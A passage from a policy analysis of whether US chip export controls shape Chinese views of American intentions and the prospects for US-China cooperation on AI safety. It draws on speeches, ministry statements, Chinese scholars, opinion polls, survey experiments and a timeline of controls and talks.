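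Any of these reasons could have produced a milder speech without a change in Xi's opinion of American intentions. The softer wording is therefore weak evidence that he saw the US as less hostile in 2026 than in 2023. The new attention to danger is more relevant to the prospects of cooperation. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the same forum, says the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

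Comparisons of this kind can go wrong if they rely on official reports instead of full texts. CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), the English-language state broadcaster's account of the 2025 speech, mentions neither a chip shortage nor monopolies. A reader with only that account would conclude that Beijing had dropped the complaint a year earlier than it did. Both points appear in foreign coverage, including the Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail as *China's premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) and a report by the German broadcaster DW.

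### What ministry statements add

The day after Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023, China's Commerce Ministry said it "firmly opposes and deplores" what it saw as American abuse of export controls, according to Global Times. It demanded that the United States drop the restrictions and promised "all necessary measures" to protect China's rights. The ministry has answered many American controls in much the same language, so its wording is evidence that Beijing objects to a rule but reveals little about how strongly the leadership feels.

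Departures from the formula are more informative. If the ministry names a specific countermeasure with a starting date, or says nothing about a rule it would normally condemn, someone has probably made a decision. A reader could apply this test to the ministry's statements of November 17, 2026, the day after Washington filed its latest rule.

Chinese trade experts sometimes supply the reasoning that the ministry leaves out. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* presents the views of Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, on the clash of autumn 2025. Many in Washington saw China's response as far out of proportion, but Cui begins with the US decision on September 29 to expand its controls. We would expect this under the spiral account, in which each side starts the story with the other's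 move, but a skilled advocate for either side would also tell it that way.

### Where Chinese scholars disagree

The scholars who write most about AI and the United States work at universities with close ties to the state, and some of their work repeats official phrases. In 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that the advantages in computing power were concentrated in "a few countries and leading enterprises." Li had said nearly the same in his speech the year before. Scholars who repeat such a line don't provide independent evidence of what Beijing believes. Their disagreements are more useful, because they show which opinions the authorities will tolerate and what the policy debate is about.

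Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, comes closest to the spiral account. In her May 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race*, she calls a "profound deficit of trust" the obstacle to cooperation and says the idea of an AI race makes the distrust worse. She argues that people who think in terms of a race assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. They then see even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive, which increases suspicion and leaves less room for dialogue. Speed also becomes the priority, so companies and governments share less information about risks.

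The essay does not mention export controls, though. Xiao brought them up in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), which appeared on May 13, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. That piece lists the controls alongside investment restrictions and technology alliances as measures that Washington increasingly justifies by national security. Xiao attributes the damage mainly to treating the whole technology as a security matter. If that is right, repealing one chip rule would help little while American officials still talked about winning a race.

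Her *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published that March, also describes a difference in how the two countries think about trust. Western governments tend to think that rules, mechanisms and transparency can build trust gradually. In China's diplomatic culture, she writes, trust is more often a condition for cooperation than its result. If Chinese leaders think this way, a control that lowers trust should do more harm to cooperation than Americans expect. But in March Xiao proposed limited cooperation on AI accidents and crisis communication even without trust, and in May she argued that such steps could rebuild a little of it. The agreement of September 2026 on an incident channel suggests that Beijing does not insist on trust first, at least when the commitment requires little of it.

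Xiao writes her articles in English for foreign readers, and she takes part in unofficial AI dialogues that she wants to continue. She therefore has a reason to stress both the harm hostility does and how much cooperation is still possible. Her colleague Sun Chenghao makes a similar appeal in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun), where he suggests that the two countries see each other as "co-risk bearers" and not only as technological competitors.

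Yan Xuetong, another professor at Tsinghua and one of China's best-known theorists of international relations, starts his analysis from power. StratNews Global's *G-2 Not Feasible, G-0 Era Coming, Says Chinese Expert* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in Delhi that the US-China relationship is one "of competition and not cooperation". *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, translated by Jia (2026), contains his longer forecast. In it, he argues that the closer two rivals are in military strength, the more intense their arms race becomes. Being close in strength also makes both more afraid of war, he argues, so they respond in kind to each other's moves and become easier to predict.

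Yan nevertheless expects that China and the United States may agree on norms for AI by 2035, including for AGI, whose dangers he thinks may be as grave as a nuclear winter. He compares this to Washington and Moscow promoting rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Those rules mainly restrained other countries, so the comparison fits the realist expectation that rivals cooperate when doing so doesn't change the balance of power between them. Trust between the two rivals plays almost no part in his forecast, although he expects other major powers to trust Washington less. He also thinks Trump dares to use "gangster-style extortion tactics" in trade because the gap in power is still wide. Yan's argument would imply, although he does not say so, that chip controls affect cooperation mainly by delaying the parity that he expects to make both sides careful.

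Wang Jisi, who studies American foreign policy at Peking University, told China-US Focus in a 2025 interview that relations would improve only when both sides abandoned zero-sum thinking about their competition. He sees more room for choice by the two governments than Yan, who thinks the competition comes from the distribution of power and would not end if Washington changed its mind.

Chinese scholars also differ on whether the controls harm China. *Why China Is Winning the Chip War* (He, 2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University, calls China's catch-up "only a matter of time", as long as China helps its firms gain an edge in older types of chip and keeps developing advanced ones. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan, is more cautious in the interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, August 2026). She says American pressure could spur Chinese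 industry, but that the effect is "not automatic". In her view, costs would rise first, substitutes for American products would come later, and a leap in capability would take a long time, if it came at all. She adds that the pressure could make the technology gap permanent if companies merely duplicated each other's work or built poor substitutes.

*Semiconductors*, a review of the Chinese debate by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, finds that participants usually frame the problem this way. They ask how well China's policies promote self-reliance, not whether the United States can slow China down. Cai's interview shows that someone can be fairly confident about the outcome of the controls and still resent the intention behind them. She thinks the controls have failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier, but she also observes that the "small yard" of technologies the Biden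 administration promised to fence off kept growing. In Copeland's theory, that is the most damaging pattern, because each new rule leads Beijing to expect another.

Cai expects little cooperation on advanced chips, training data or the core capabilities of models. She thinks cooperation is realistic on human control of nuclear decisions, shared methods for testing dangerous models and a way to report serious accidents. Her list is close to Xiao's, though she puts more weight on competition. The scholars disagree much more about the origin of the rivalry than about which agreements are possible.

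Loosening the controls doesn't necessarily improve Chinese opinion of American motives. In August 2025 Washington required the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD to give it 15% of their revenue from AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. Chen and Chen (2025) called the policy "heavily biased toward revenue rather than risk mitigation" in *Divergence without divorce*, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily. A concession is weak evidence of goodwill when the government making it earns money from it. This one also gives Chinese readers a reason to doubt that the chips ever endangered American security.

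The perceived hostility explanation depends on Beijing being able to distinguish a US wish for security from a US wish to hold China down, but some Chinese analysts may not see these as separate motives. Sun, interviewed in The Carter Center's *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, interprets the Trump administration's national security strategy as making economic security the organising principle of competition with China. In his reading, the two countries are competing for control of the material and technological foundations of power. If American security includes keeping a technological lead, even a sincere assurance that the controls only protect American security would not reassure Beijing.

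### What company founders can tell us

Founders are a good source on the controls' practical effect. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese technology outlet in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the party newspaper People's Daily in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, although he admitted that Huawei's were a generation behind American ones.

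Their companies also have different interests, since DeepSeek needs to buy chips, while Huawei sells them and gains customers in China when Nvidia cannot deliver. Ren's interview also seems to have had a political purpose, since it appeared on the front page while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in London. Neither man's remarks are evidence of what Xi thinks about American motives, but they help us judge whether official complaints about a chip shortage are exaggerated. Liang's answer suggests that these complaints were not exaggerated in 2024.

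### What the polls show

Opinion polls are the only Chinese sources with numbers, but they are also the furthest from Beijing's decision-making, and respondents may censor themselves. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports a telephone poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, an American organisation founded by former president Jimmy Carter. The Carter Center also ran two online surveys with Emory University. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports the second, which was the first full round of a regular survey called China Pulse.

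| Date | Pollster and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Eurasia Group Foundation | 39% favourable to the United States, 28% unfavourable, 33% neutral |
| April 2024 | Tsinghua University | 81% unfavourable to the US government |
| September 2024 | Carter Center and Emory, 2,211 complete answers online, ages 18 to 54 | 23.5% favourable to the United States and its people, 33.1% unfavourable, 43.4% neutral |
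| April 25 to June 16, 2025 | Chicago Council and Carter Center, 1,002 by telephone | 17% see the United States as a friend of China, 83% do not |
| October 27, 2025 to January 1, 2026 | China Pulse, 2,506 online | 73% see the United States as a threat to China's national security |

Much of the variation between polls comes from differences in their questions and answer options. Two polls taken within five months of each other in 2024 put unfavourable opinion of the US at 81% and 33.1%, but the first asked about the US government, while the second included the American people and offered a neutral answer. The 2025 poll in which 17% saw the US as a friend offered only two answers, so many of the rest may have been indifferent rather than hostile.

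The 2020 and September 2024 polls are the best pair for comparing opinion before and after the first broad chip controls, because both allowed a neutral answer. Favourable opinion fell by more than 15 points, but unfavourable opinion rose by only five, so most of the change was towards neutrality. The chip controls may have had little to do with this change, since different organisations drew the two samples and the years between them included the pandemic and several disputes over Taiwan. The 2020 figure is also an imperfect baseline, because it came after the 2018 tariffs and the action against Huawei, and more than a quarter of respondents already had an unfavourable view.

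Zeller and colleagues cite a more relevant result, from a Tsinghua poll in which 87.6% of respondents agreed that the United States was actively trying to limit China's development. If China's leaders share that view, another control can hardly make the United States seem much more hostile to them. In the worked example, a country that started out 90% sure that the other was hostile became only 93% sure. But the 87.6% is a share of respondents, not a degree of certainty, and someone who agreed might be almost certain or merely think it likely.

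Opinion can also improve quickly. On May 12, 2025, in the middle of the telephone poll, the two governments announced a truce in their tariff war. The share who saw the United States as a friend rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. Judging by the percentages, a little under half of the respondents answered before the truce. With groups of that size, the first increase is only just larger than chance could explain, and the second is less likely to be due to chance. The truce concerned tariffs, not chips, but these increases suggest that Chinese distrust is not fixed.

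When China Pulse respondents chose the best response to continued American chip restrictions, 40% preferred limits on rare-earth exports, 35% more investment in China's chip industry, 21% getting around the rules through third countries and only 4% negotiation with the United States. In a trade war, 62% wanted their government to retaliate even if this harmed China's economy. These figures suggest that Beijing would face little public resistance to countermeasures. They don't show that the public opposes talks, since respondents had to choose between negotiation and more forceful options, and 57% expected the trade conflict to end in a balanced agreement. The published results don't cover whether China should cooperate on AI safety.

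### Belief or bargaining position

A Chinese official who complains about the controls may believe that Washington wants to hold China down. The official may also want concessions in the next round of talks, or the sympathy of developing countries that worry about being left out of AI. The complaint can be worded the same way in each case, so we have to look for other signs of what Chinese officials believe.

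If Beijing complained about the controls only to gain bargaining power, its complaints should be strongest when Americans are listening and weaker at home. Xi did roughly the opposite when he blamed the United States by name before a Chinese audience in 2023 but not before foreign guests in 2026. By China's own account, its officials also complained about the restrictions behind closed doors in Geneva in 2024. This suggests that Beijing believes its complaints, although domestic politics could explain the 2023 speech just as well. Records of the leadership's own meetings would be far better evidence, but none are public.

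Statements are more credible when they weaken the speaker's position. When Li acknowledged a chip shortage in 2025, he in effect told Washington that the controls were working, which no negotiator would want to reveal. His speech is therefore good evidence that the shortage was real. It is weaker evidence about his view of American motives, because the accusation of monopoly did not weaken his position.

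Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake than words. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls clearly accelerated China's long-standing effort to make its own chips. An essay in American Affairs goes further and disputes that China always pursued self-reliance aggressively in this industry. It argues that without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. Companies make a real sacrifice when they accept worse equipment, and so does a country whose companies order few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence.

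But these actions don't show that Beijing believes the United States is hostile, only that it does not count on American supplies. It would prepare for the next restriction even if it considered Washington's motives purely defensive. It may also want to protect its own chipmakers from Nvidia. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that China seeks both access to advanced American chips and stronger domestic production. On that reading, complaining about the controls helps with the first aim and investment helps with the second, so Chinese leaders can use their complaints to bargain and still mean them.

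Judging by the public record, China's leaders probably believe the United States wants to hold their country back, but it is much less clear that the chip controls gave them this belief. Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era Is a Bet* (2025) dates China's turn to self-reliance in chips to geopolitical incidents in 1999, the year American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the accelerated push to 2018, the year of the ZTE ban.

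## Separating the effect of controls from older distrust

A poll can show that many Chinese people distrust the United States, but not that the controls are the reason. The US government is more likely to impose restrictions when relations are already bad, and the disputes behind those bad relations, such as the one over Taiwan, also turn Chinese opinion against the United States. Chinese editors and censors influence how much people hear about a new rule. If opinion is worse after the rule than before, the cause could be the rule itself, the underlying disputes or the media coverage.

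Researchers can avoid much of this problem with a survey experiment. They remind some randomly chosen respondents of an American restriction, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the reminder is assigned at random, older distrust should be about equally common in both groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the reminder caused the difference.

### Reminders of American restrictions

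Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, separated the effect of US restrictions from older distrust in three surveys of about 3,000 Chinese internet users each. The first, in April 2019, took place during a truce in the trade war. The second, in July and August 2019, came soon after Washington had raised tariffs sharply and put Huawei on the Entity List. By the third, in April and May 2021, Joe Biden was president and had kept Trump's tariffs.

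The results closest to the chip dispute come from two experiments on high technology, one in each of the 2019 surveys. Steinberg and Tan reminded a random group of respondents about American restrictions on high-technology products, then asked about technology cooperation with foreign firms. Respondents who got the reminder were "much less likely" to favour cooperation than those who did not. Steinberg and Tan say these results closely mirror their trade results, which they report in more detail.

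Respondents in the trade experiments rated what "China should do with its international trade policy" on a scale from 0 (raise barriers a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot), with 5 for no change. In April 2019 and in 2021, the reminder was one sentence saying that Washington had raised tariffs or similar barriers that year on many imported goods. The summer 2019 version also named China and other trading partners.

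| Survey | Average support for open trade without a reminder | Change with a reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July and August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April and May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

If the reminder had no effect, a gap as large as any of these would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For 2021, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, is 0.7 to 1.1 points. The one-sentence reminder raised the share who wanted higher barriers by 13 to 18 percentage points, although most respondents would probably have given the same kind of answer without it.

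In the summer of 2019, Steinberg and Tan also tested whether it matters that China is the target. They told one group that Washington had raised tariffs on all its major trading partners, and another that it had raised them most on China while cancelling increases for others. Average support was 3.64 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. If people react to chip rules in the same way, applying a rule to many countries, as the Biden administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule, would do little to reduce resentment in China. Respondents reacted less when they also read that retaliatory tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules. That information restored 0.4 points of support, more than half of what the reminder had taken away, but no comparable rules bind the two governments on AI.

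Chinese respondents do not seem to have been only repeating propaganda. The effect was about the same size in all three surveys, although the party newspaper People's Daily covered trade far more in the summer of 2019 than at the other times. People who followed the news closely reacted more strongly than others did to only one of the reminders, about tariffs aimed at China.

Steinberg and Tan also ran a similar experiment in Argentina in December 2019, days after Trump announced higher tariffs on its steel and aluminium. Among 1,216 respondents, a reminder of the tariffs cut support for freer trade by 7.6 percentage points. Argentina is not competing with the United States for primacy, so people can resent an American restriction without a great-power rivalry. This counts against a strict realist account, in which such resentment only reflects an existing rivalry.

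### Retaliation or a general retreat

People who learn of a foreign restriction may want to retaliate against the other country, which Steinberg and Tan call direct reciprocity. They may also become less willing to cooperate with anyone, which is generalized reciprocity. To separate the two, Steinberg and Tan added a question about trade with the United States to the 2021 survey. If people only wanted to retaliate, their changed opinion of trade with the United States should explain the whole fall in support for trade in general.

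Retaliation explained little of the fall in support for trade in general. The reminder lowered support for trade with the United States by 0.17 points, and each point of support for trade with the United States was associated with 0.45 points of support for trade in general. Retaliation therefore accounts for about 0.17 × 0.45 ≈ 0.08 points, or 9% of the total effect of 0.90. Steinberg and Tan take the other 91% as a sign of a general retreat from cooperation.

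This split is much less certain than the total effect. The 91% is a remainder, so it includes every reason other than retaliation. The reminder was assigned at random, but support for trade with the United States was not, so some other trait could influence both answers. The order of the questions may also matter. Steinberg and Tan cite a study in which a different order made one such share four times as large, though even an increase of that size here would leave retaliation explaining less than 40% of the total effect. Support for trade with the United States was also only 2.6 without any reminder, so it had less room to fall than support for trade in general.

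If Chinese leaders reacted like these respondents, chip controls would make them warier of all foreign partners, not just of Washington. There is some sign of this in technology, where Steinberg and Tan quote Xi as saying in 2018 that rising protectionism was forcing China to rely on itself. But China's proposals for global AI rules and its new international organisation show the opposite in AI diplomacy. A government can evidently seek more foreign partners while reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers.

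### An experiment about the AI race

Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, came closer to AI. They reminded some Chinese internet users of US-China competition in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, then asked respondents how willing they were to share personal data with private companies, local government and the central government. Before the fieldwork, Larsen (2021) registered a plan, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, to survey 2,400 people in groups of 250 to 300.

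The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies and more likely to see data as a key input for Chinese companies that develop AI. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is probably the reason, because men and university graduates reacted most strongly. This evidence is indirect, and results for subgroups are less reliable than results for the whole sample.

The experiment suggests an effect that questions about trust would not measure. Someone who gives up privacy to help Chinese AI companies is contributing to a national effort, which is how Triolo's race would gain public support. But one of the reminders was about AI competition, not sanctions, so belief in a race may produce some of this reaction even without export controls.

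### Provocation and the security dilemma

Restrictions can also change what people expect of their own government. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese leaders who point to a foreign provocation face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Their evidence came from two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, which uses a real event in place of random assignment.

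The real event was the return of American naval patrols to the South China Sea. In Majalla's *China’s Self-Defeating Nationalism*, one of the researchers recalls that disapproval of the Chinese government rose in the days after the patrols, which Beijing had not used force to stop. Restraint therefore made the government less popular at home, although it could reduce the disapproval with angry statements.

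If chip rules work in the same way, a ministry that denounces a rule as an attack on China makes it harder for the leadership to do nothing. This could help explain why Beijing answers some controls with countermeasures. But a licensing rule is less visible than a warship near islands that China claims, and the government can choose how loudly to complain. Xi's decision not to mention chips in his July 2026 speech would have kept the pressure to respond low.

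None of these studies measured perceived hostility directly. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) came closer, using a survey experiment in China and the United States. It tested whether people fail to see how their own country's defensive steps look to the other country. It found evidence of this failure in both publics, and more of it among Chinese respondents.

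They also found that considering the other side's perspective, a common remedy, changed respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, attributes this kind of failure to different biases in the two countries. American observers project their own point of view onto China, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary. A Chinese respondent who tries to imagine Washington's motives may therefore imagine hostile ones.

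Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, looked for other ways to calm such fears. They surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, before and after the October 2022 chip rules. They prompted respondents to think about things that, in theory, should make rivals less afraid: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side fears the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

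This supports the spiral account's explanation of the problem but casts doubt on its remedy, reassurance. It also fits Jervis's idea of a deep security dilemma, which no reassurance can resolve. But a survey prompt is much weaker than a costly signal such as a lasting change in the chip rules, and Bell and Quek's results don't show how people would react to that kind of signal.

The balance of power also affects opinion. Schweinberger (2022) reports parallel experiments in China and the United States on how changes in that balance influence support for economic cooperation. As realists would expect, the results fit the idea that people worry about unequal gains, and that citizens of the declining power are therefore more critical of cooperation than citizens of the rising one. This suggests that the balance of power may be a greater obstacle to public support for cooperation in the United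 States than in China.

### From a reminder to a new chip rule

An experiment that reminds people of a policy may understate or overstate the policy's effect on opinion. Most respondents already knew about the trade war, so it also influenced the control group's answers, and the comparison may understate the effect of American tariffs. But respondents answered soon after the reminder, and its effect could fade within days. People can also avoid news in ordinary life. According to *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, foreign criticism of China affected citizens who would have avoided reading it but not those who chose to read it. An experiment that shows everyone the same text may therefore exaggerate the effect the same news would have outside the experiment.

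Steinberg and Tan's surveys allow a rough check against real events. Average support for open trade among respondents who weren't given a reminder fell by about two points between April and the summer of 2019, three times the effect of a reminder. In May, the US had raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25% and restricted sales to Huawei. Differences in age, income and education between the two samples did not explain the fall. Support was still about as low in the spring of 2021, which suggests that these events had a lasting effect, at least while the tariffs stayed in place.

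The two samples in this comparison were not randomly assigned, so they may differ in ways that nobody measured. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the Huawei restriction, which resembles a chip control, from the effect of the tariffs.

Respondents may also have given answers they thought were safe. Gueorguiev points out in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that in China it is safer to post a hawkish comment than a conciliatory one. This caution affects both groups in an experiment, so most of it cancels out when researchers compare them. The reminder would distort the result, however, if it made respondents feel they ought to sound patriotic. Pressure to sound patriotic is not an obvious explanation for the April 2019 and 2021 results, because the state press was consistently praising free trade at the time, and respondents who read the reminder moved away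 from that position.

The largest gap is between trade and AI safety. Opening a market exposes Chinese companies to competition, but a channel for reporting AI incidents does not, so people who want higher tariffs might still want the channel. Gueorguiev's two 2021 surveys, of roughly 3,000 and 2,500 internet users, are useful here because he asked about cooperation in general, with examples such as conflict resolution, climate change and nuclear disarmament. In both, about 87% thought arguments for future cooperation were possibly or definitely worth listening to.

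Gueorguiev also asked respondents what lay behind Western criticism of China. About a quarter chose a desire to contain China, and nearly 60% chose fear of China's rise. In the first survey, those who chose containment were only slightly less open to cooperation than those who chose fear (by about 0.05 points on a four-point scale) or misunderstanding (by about 0.10 points). These are correlations, and few respondents thought the criticism was well meant, so there was hardly any trusting group for comparison. Still, people can evidently believe that Washington wants to contain China and remain willing to hear the case for working with it. In the same surveys, random exposure to Western criticism changed such views little.

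The experiments therefore support some steps between a chip rule and a lost agreement much better than others. There is strong evidence that American restrictions make Chinese internet users less willing to cooperate economically, including on technology. There is moderate evidence that the Chinese public sees defensive acts as hostile, but those studies did not test export controls. There is only weak evidence that perceived hostility is what makes people less willing to cooperate. They may instead be reacting to unfair treatment, or to learning that their country depends on a supplier who can cut it off. If so, persuading them that Washington's motives are defensive would do little to restore their willingness to cooperate.

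No published experiment seems to have tested how chip controls affect people's views on AI safety cooperation. A good experiment would tell some respondents about a control, vary whether its stated purpose was military or economic, and ask all respondents about each level of cooperation, from talks to a verified limit.

### From the public to the leadership

Survey results could be evidence about Beijing's behavior, because public opinion might constrain the leaders or the leaders might react as other people do.

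The evidence that public opinion constrains China's leaders is mixed. Steinberg and Tan note that the government asked for public comments in 2018 on how to answer Trump's tariffs, then said it had public support when it retaliated. Leaders could have done this because they feared the public or because they wanted an excuse. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* describes the same division among observers of China. Some think popular nationalism drives policy, while others think public opinion is a tool that the propaganda authorities manage.

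Several findings suggest that China's leaders can limit public disapproval when they compromise. For *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston asked Chinese respondents in 2015 about an imagined conflict with Japan. Leaders who made concessions could win approval by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's peaceful identity, citing the harm conflict would do to its development, or accepting United Nations mediation. According to *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Chinese citizens disapprove when their government explicitly threatens force and then does nothing, but they approve of vague threats even when no action follows. Beijing can therefore complain about a chip rule in strong but general terms and continue talks about AI.

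According to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Xi decides how to respond to most major provocations and is unlikely to lash out just to satisfy the public. Lower officials are more exposed to criticism from their peers, at least at politically sensitive times. Public anger would therefore be a greater risk to the officials running an incident channel than to the decision to create one.

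Leaders may also react much like the public, whether or not they fear it. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one in each pair from political elites and the other from ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss drew on five surveys in China and found both internet users and elites more hawkish than citizens in general. An online sample may therefore be closer to elites in hawkishness than a representative sample would be.

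The Politburo Standing Committee is an extreme case of an elite, however, and it discusses policy as a group. In a large experiment reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (Kertzer et al., 2025), groups began with a higher estimate of an opponent's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. Resolve is not the same as hostility, but if China's leaders judge American motives in a similar way, one more chip control or one concession would change their opinion less than the surveys suggest.

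Official Chinese texts offer evidence from closer to the leadership. In Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*, one of the researchers describes his colleagues' analysis of almost half a million science and technology articles in Chinese government newspapers from 2005 to 2022. Terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" became much more frequent in 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, and party and government documents show a similar change. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and the terms express a fear of dependence more than a refusal to cooperate. Even so, the timing makes it more likely that American restrictions affected official thinking as well as public opinion.

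Chinese public opinion probably does little to constrain the government in AI talks. Few people follow the details of an incident channel, and the government controls most of what they read about it. But a concession that visibly followed an American threat would be harder to defend. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, backing down in the face of American military threats was the only approach that did not win leaders approval.

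## Comparing the dates of controls and talks, 2022 to January 2025

If the chip controls damage cooperation on AI, some of the damage should show in what Beijing did after each new rule. Beijing can respond to a rule by calling off a meeting, for example, and outsiders can date both events. For each tightening or loosening of the controls, we can record what Beijing said, whether it imposed a countermeasure, whether it cancelled, delayed or downgraded an AI talk within 90 days, and what the next step in AI cooperation was. The 90-day limit is arbitrary. A longer one would catch slower reactions, but also more events unrelated to chips.

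The table covers the Biden administration's four main rules from October 2022 to January 2025. All four tightened export controls, so this period can't show whether cooperation recovers when Washington loosens them.

| Rule | What it restricted | Beijing's words and countermeasures | AI talks in the next 90 days | Next step in AI cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 7, 2022** | Sales to China of the best AI chips, tools for making advanced chips, and parts for supercomputers | The Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to keep its lead in technology. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December but imposed no restriction. | None existed | Both countries joined a call for responsible military AI in The Hague, February 2023 |
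| **October 17, 2023** | Slower AI chips that the 2022 rule had missed, and some gaming chips | The Commerce Ministry "firmly opposes" the rule. Three days later China announced export licences for some types of graphite. | No cancellation | Bletchley summit after 15 days, Woodside agreement after 29 |
| **December 2, 2024** | The fast memory that AI chips need, 24 types of chipmaking tool, and sales to 140 more companies | The Commerce Ministry spoke of economic coercion. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. | No meeting had a date | None with the United States before Biden left office |
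| **January 13, 2025** | AI chips worldwide, with exemptions for close allies, and the parameters of the most advanced closed models | The Commerce Ministry again spoke of abuse. It announced no countermeasure specifically against this rule. | No meeting had a date | None with the United States before Biden left office |

### October 2022: no AI talks to call off

When the first broad rule appeared, the two governments had no official AI dialogue for Beijing to cancel. Two months earlier, Beijing had already cut military contacts and suspended talks on climate and drugs in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

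The Taiwan crisis also influenced the timing of the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a history of the administration's China policy, found that an initial plan for the controls was ready by late 2021 but that departments kept arguing about it. The Treasury expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. One official said that China's reaction to the Pelosi visit "enabled us to pull the trigger". Relations were therefore already bad before the rule and helped bring it about, so the chip rule could easily be blamed for damage done by the Taiwan crisis. The date the controls began is also uncertain, because Washington had privately told Nvidia on August 26 that it was restricting sales of its best AI chips to China.

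Xi still met Biden in Bali 38 days after the rule. He agreed provisionally to a private channel between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, soon to be China's top diplomat. The Carnegie Endowment history attributes the stall that followed to the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, and to friction over Taiwan arms sales and technology controls. This is the clearest sign in the period that controls delayed contact between the two governments. The channel began work only in May 2023. Sullivan and Wang later used it to prepare the AI dialogue, so the AI talks may have been delayed too. But the history gives three causes without weighing them, and it relies mainly on American officials' recollections.

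### October 2023: two agreements within a month

The October 2023 rule is a better test, because Beijing had meetings it could have cancelled in response. The rule's new performance thresholds covered the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China. China responded by requiring licences for graphite exports, which affects battery makers. But ten days after the rule was issued, Wang Yi was in Washington to finish preparing a summit.

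On November 1, 2023, China took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where it signed a declaration with the United States and other governments. In it, the governments acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

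The two sides described that agreement a little differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement vaguer because it listed AI alongside subjects such as drugs. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a separate report on the agreement, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Biden also told Xi that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technologies from undermining its security.

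Beijing accepted its first official AI dialogue with Washington a month after a major tightening of the chip rules, without any relief from them. This counts against a simple version of the spiral account, in which every tightening makes Beijing withdraw. Beijing did get a different concession, however. According to the 2026 Carnegie Endowment history, Washington took a Chinese police institute off the Entity List in return for help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The removal gave China no access to AI chips, but Chinese officials could show it to their superiors as a concession.

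Officials had also been negotiating over the summit since late summer, in what the Pacific Forum called a "veritable gabfest" compared with the earlier Biden years. By October, cancelling would have meant giving up a visit to the United States that both leaders had reasons to want.

### What happened in Geneva

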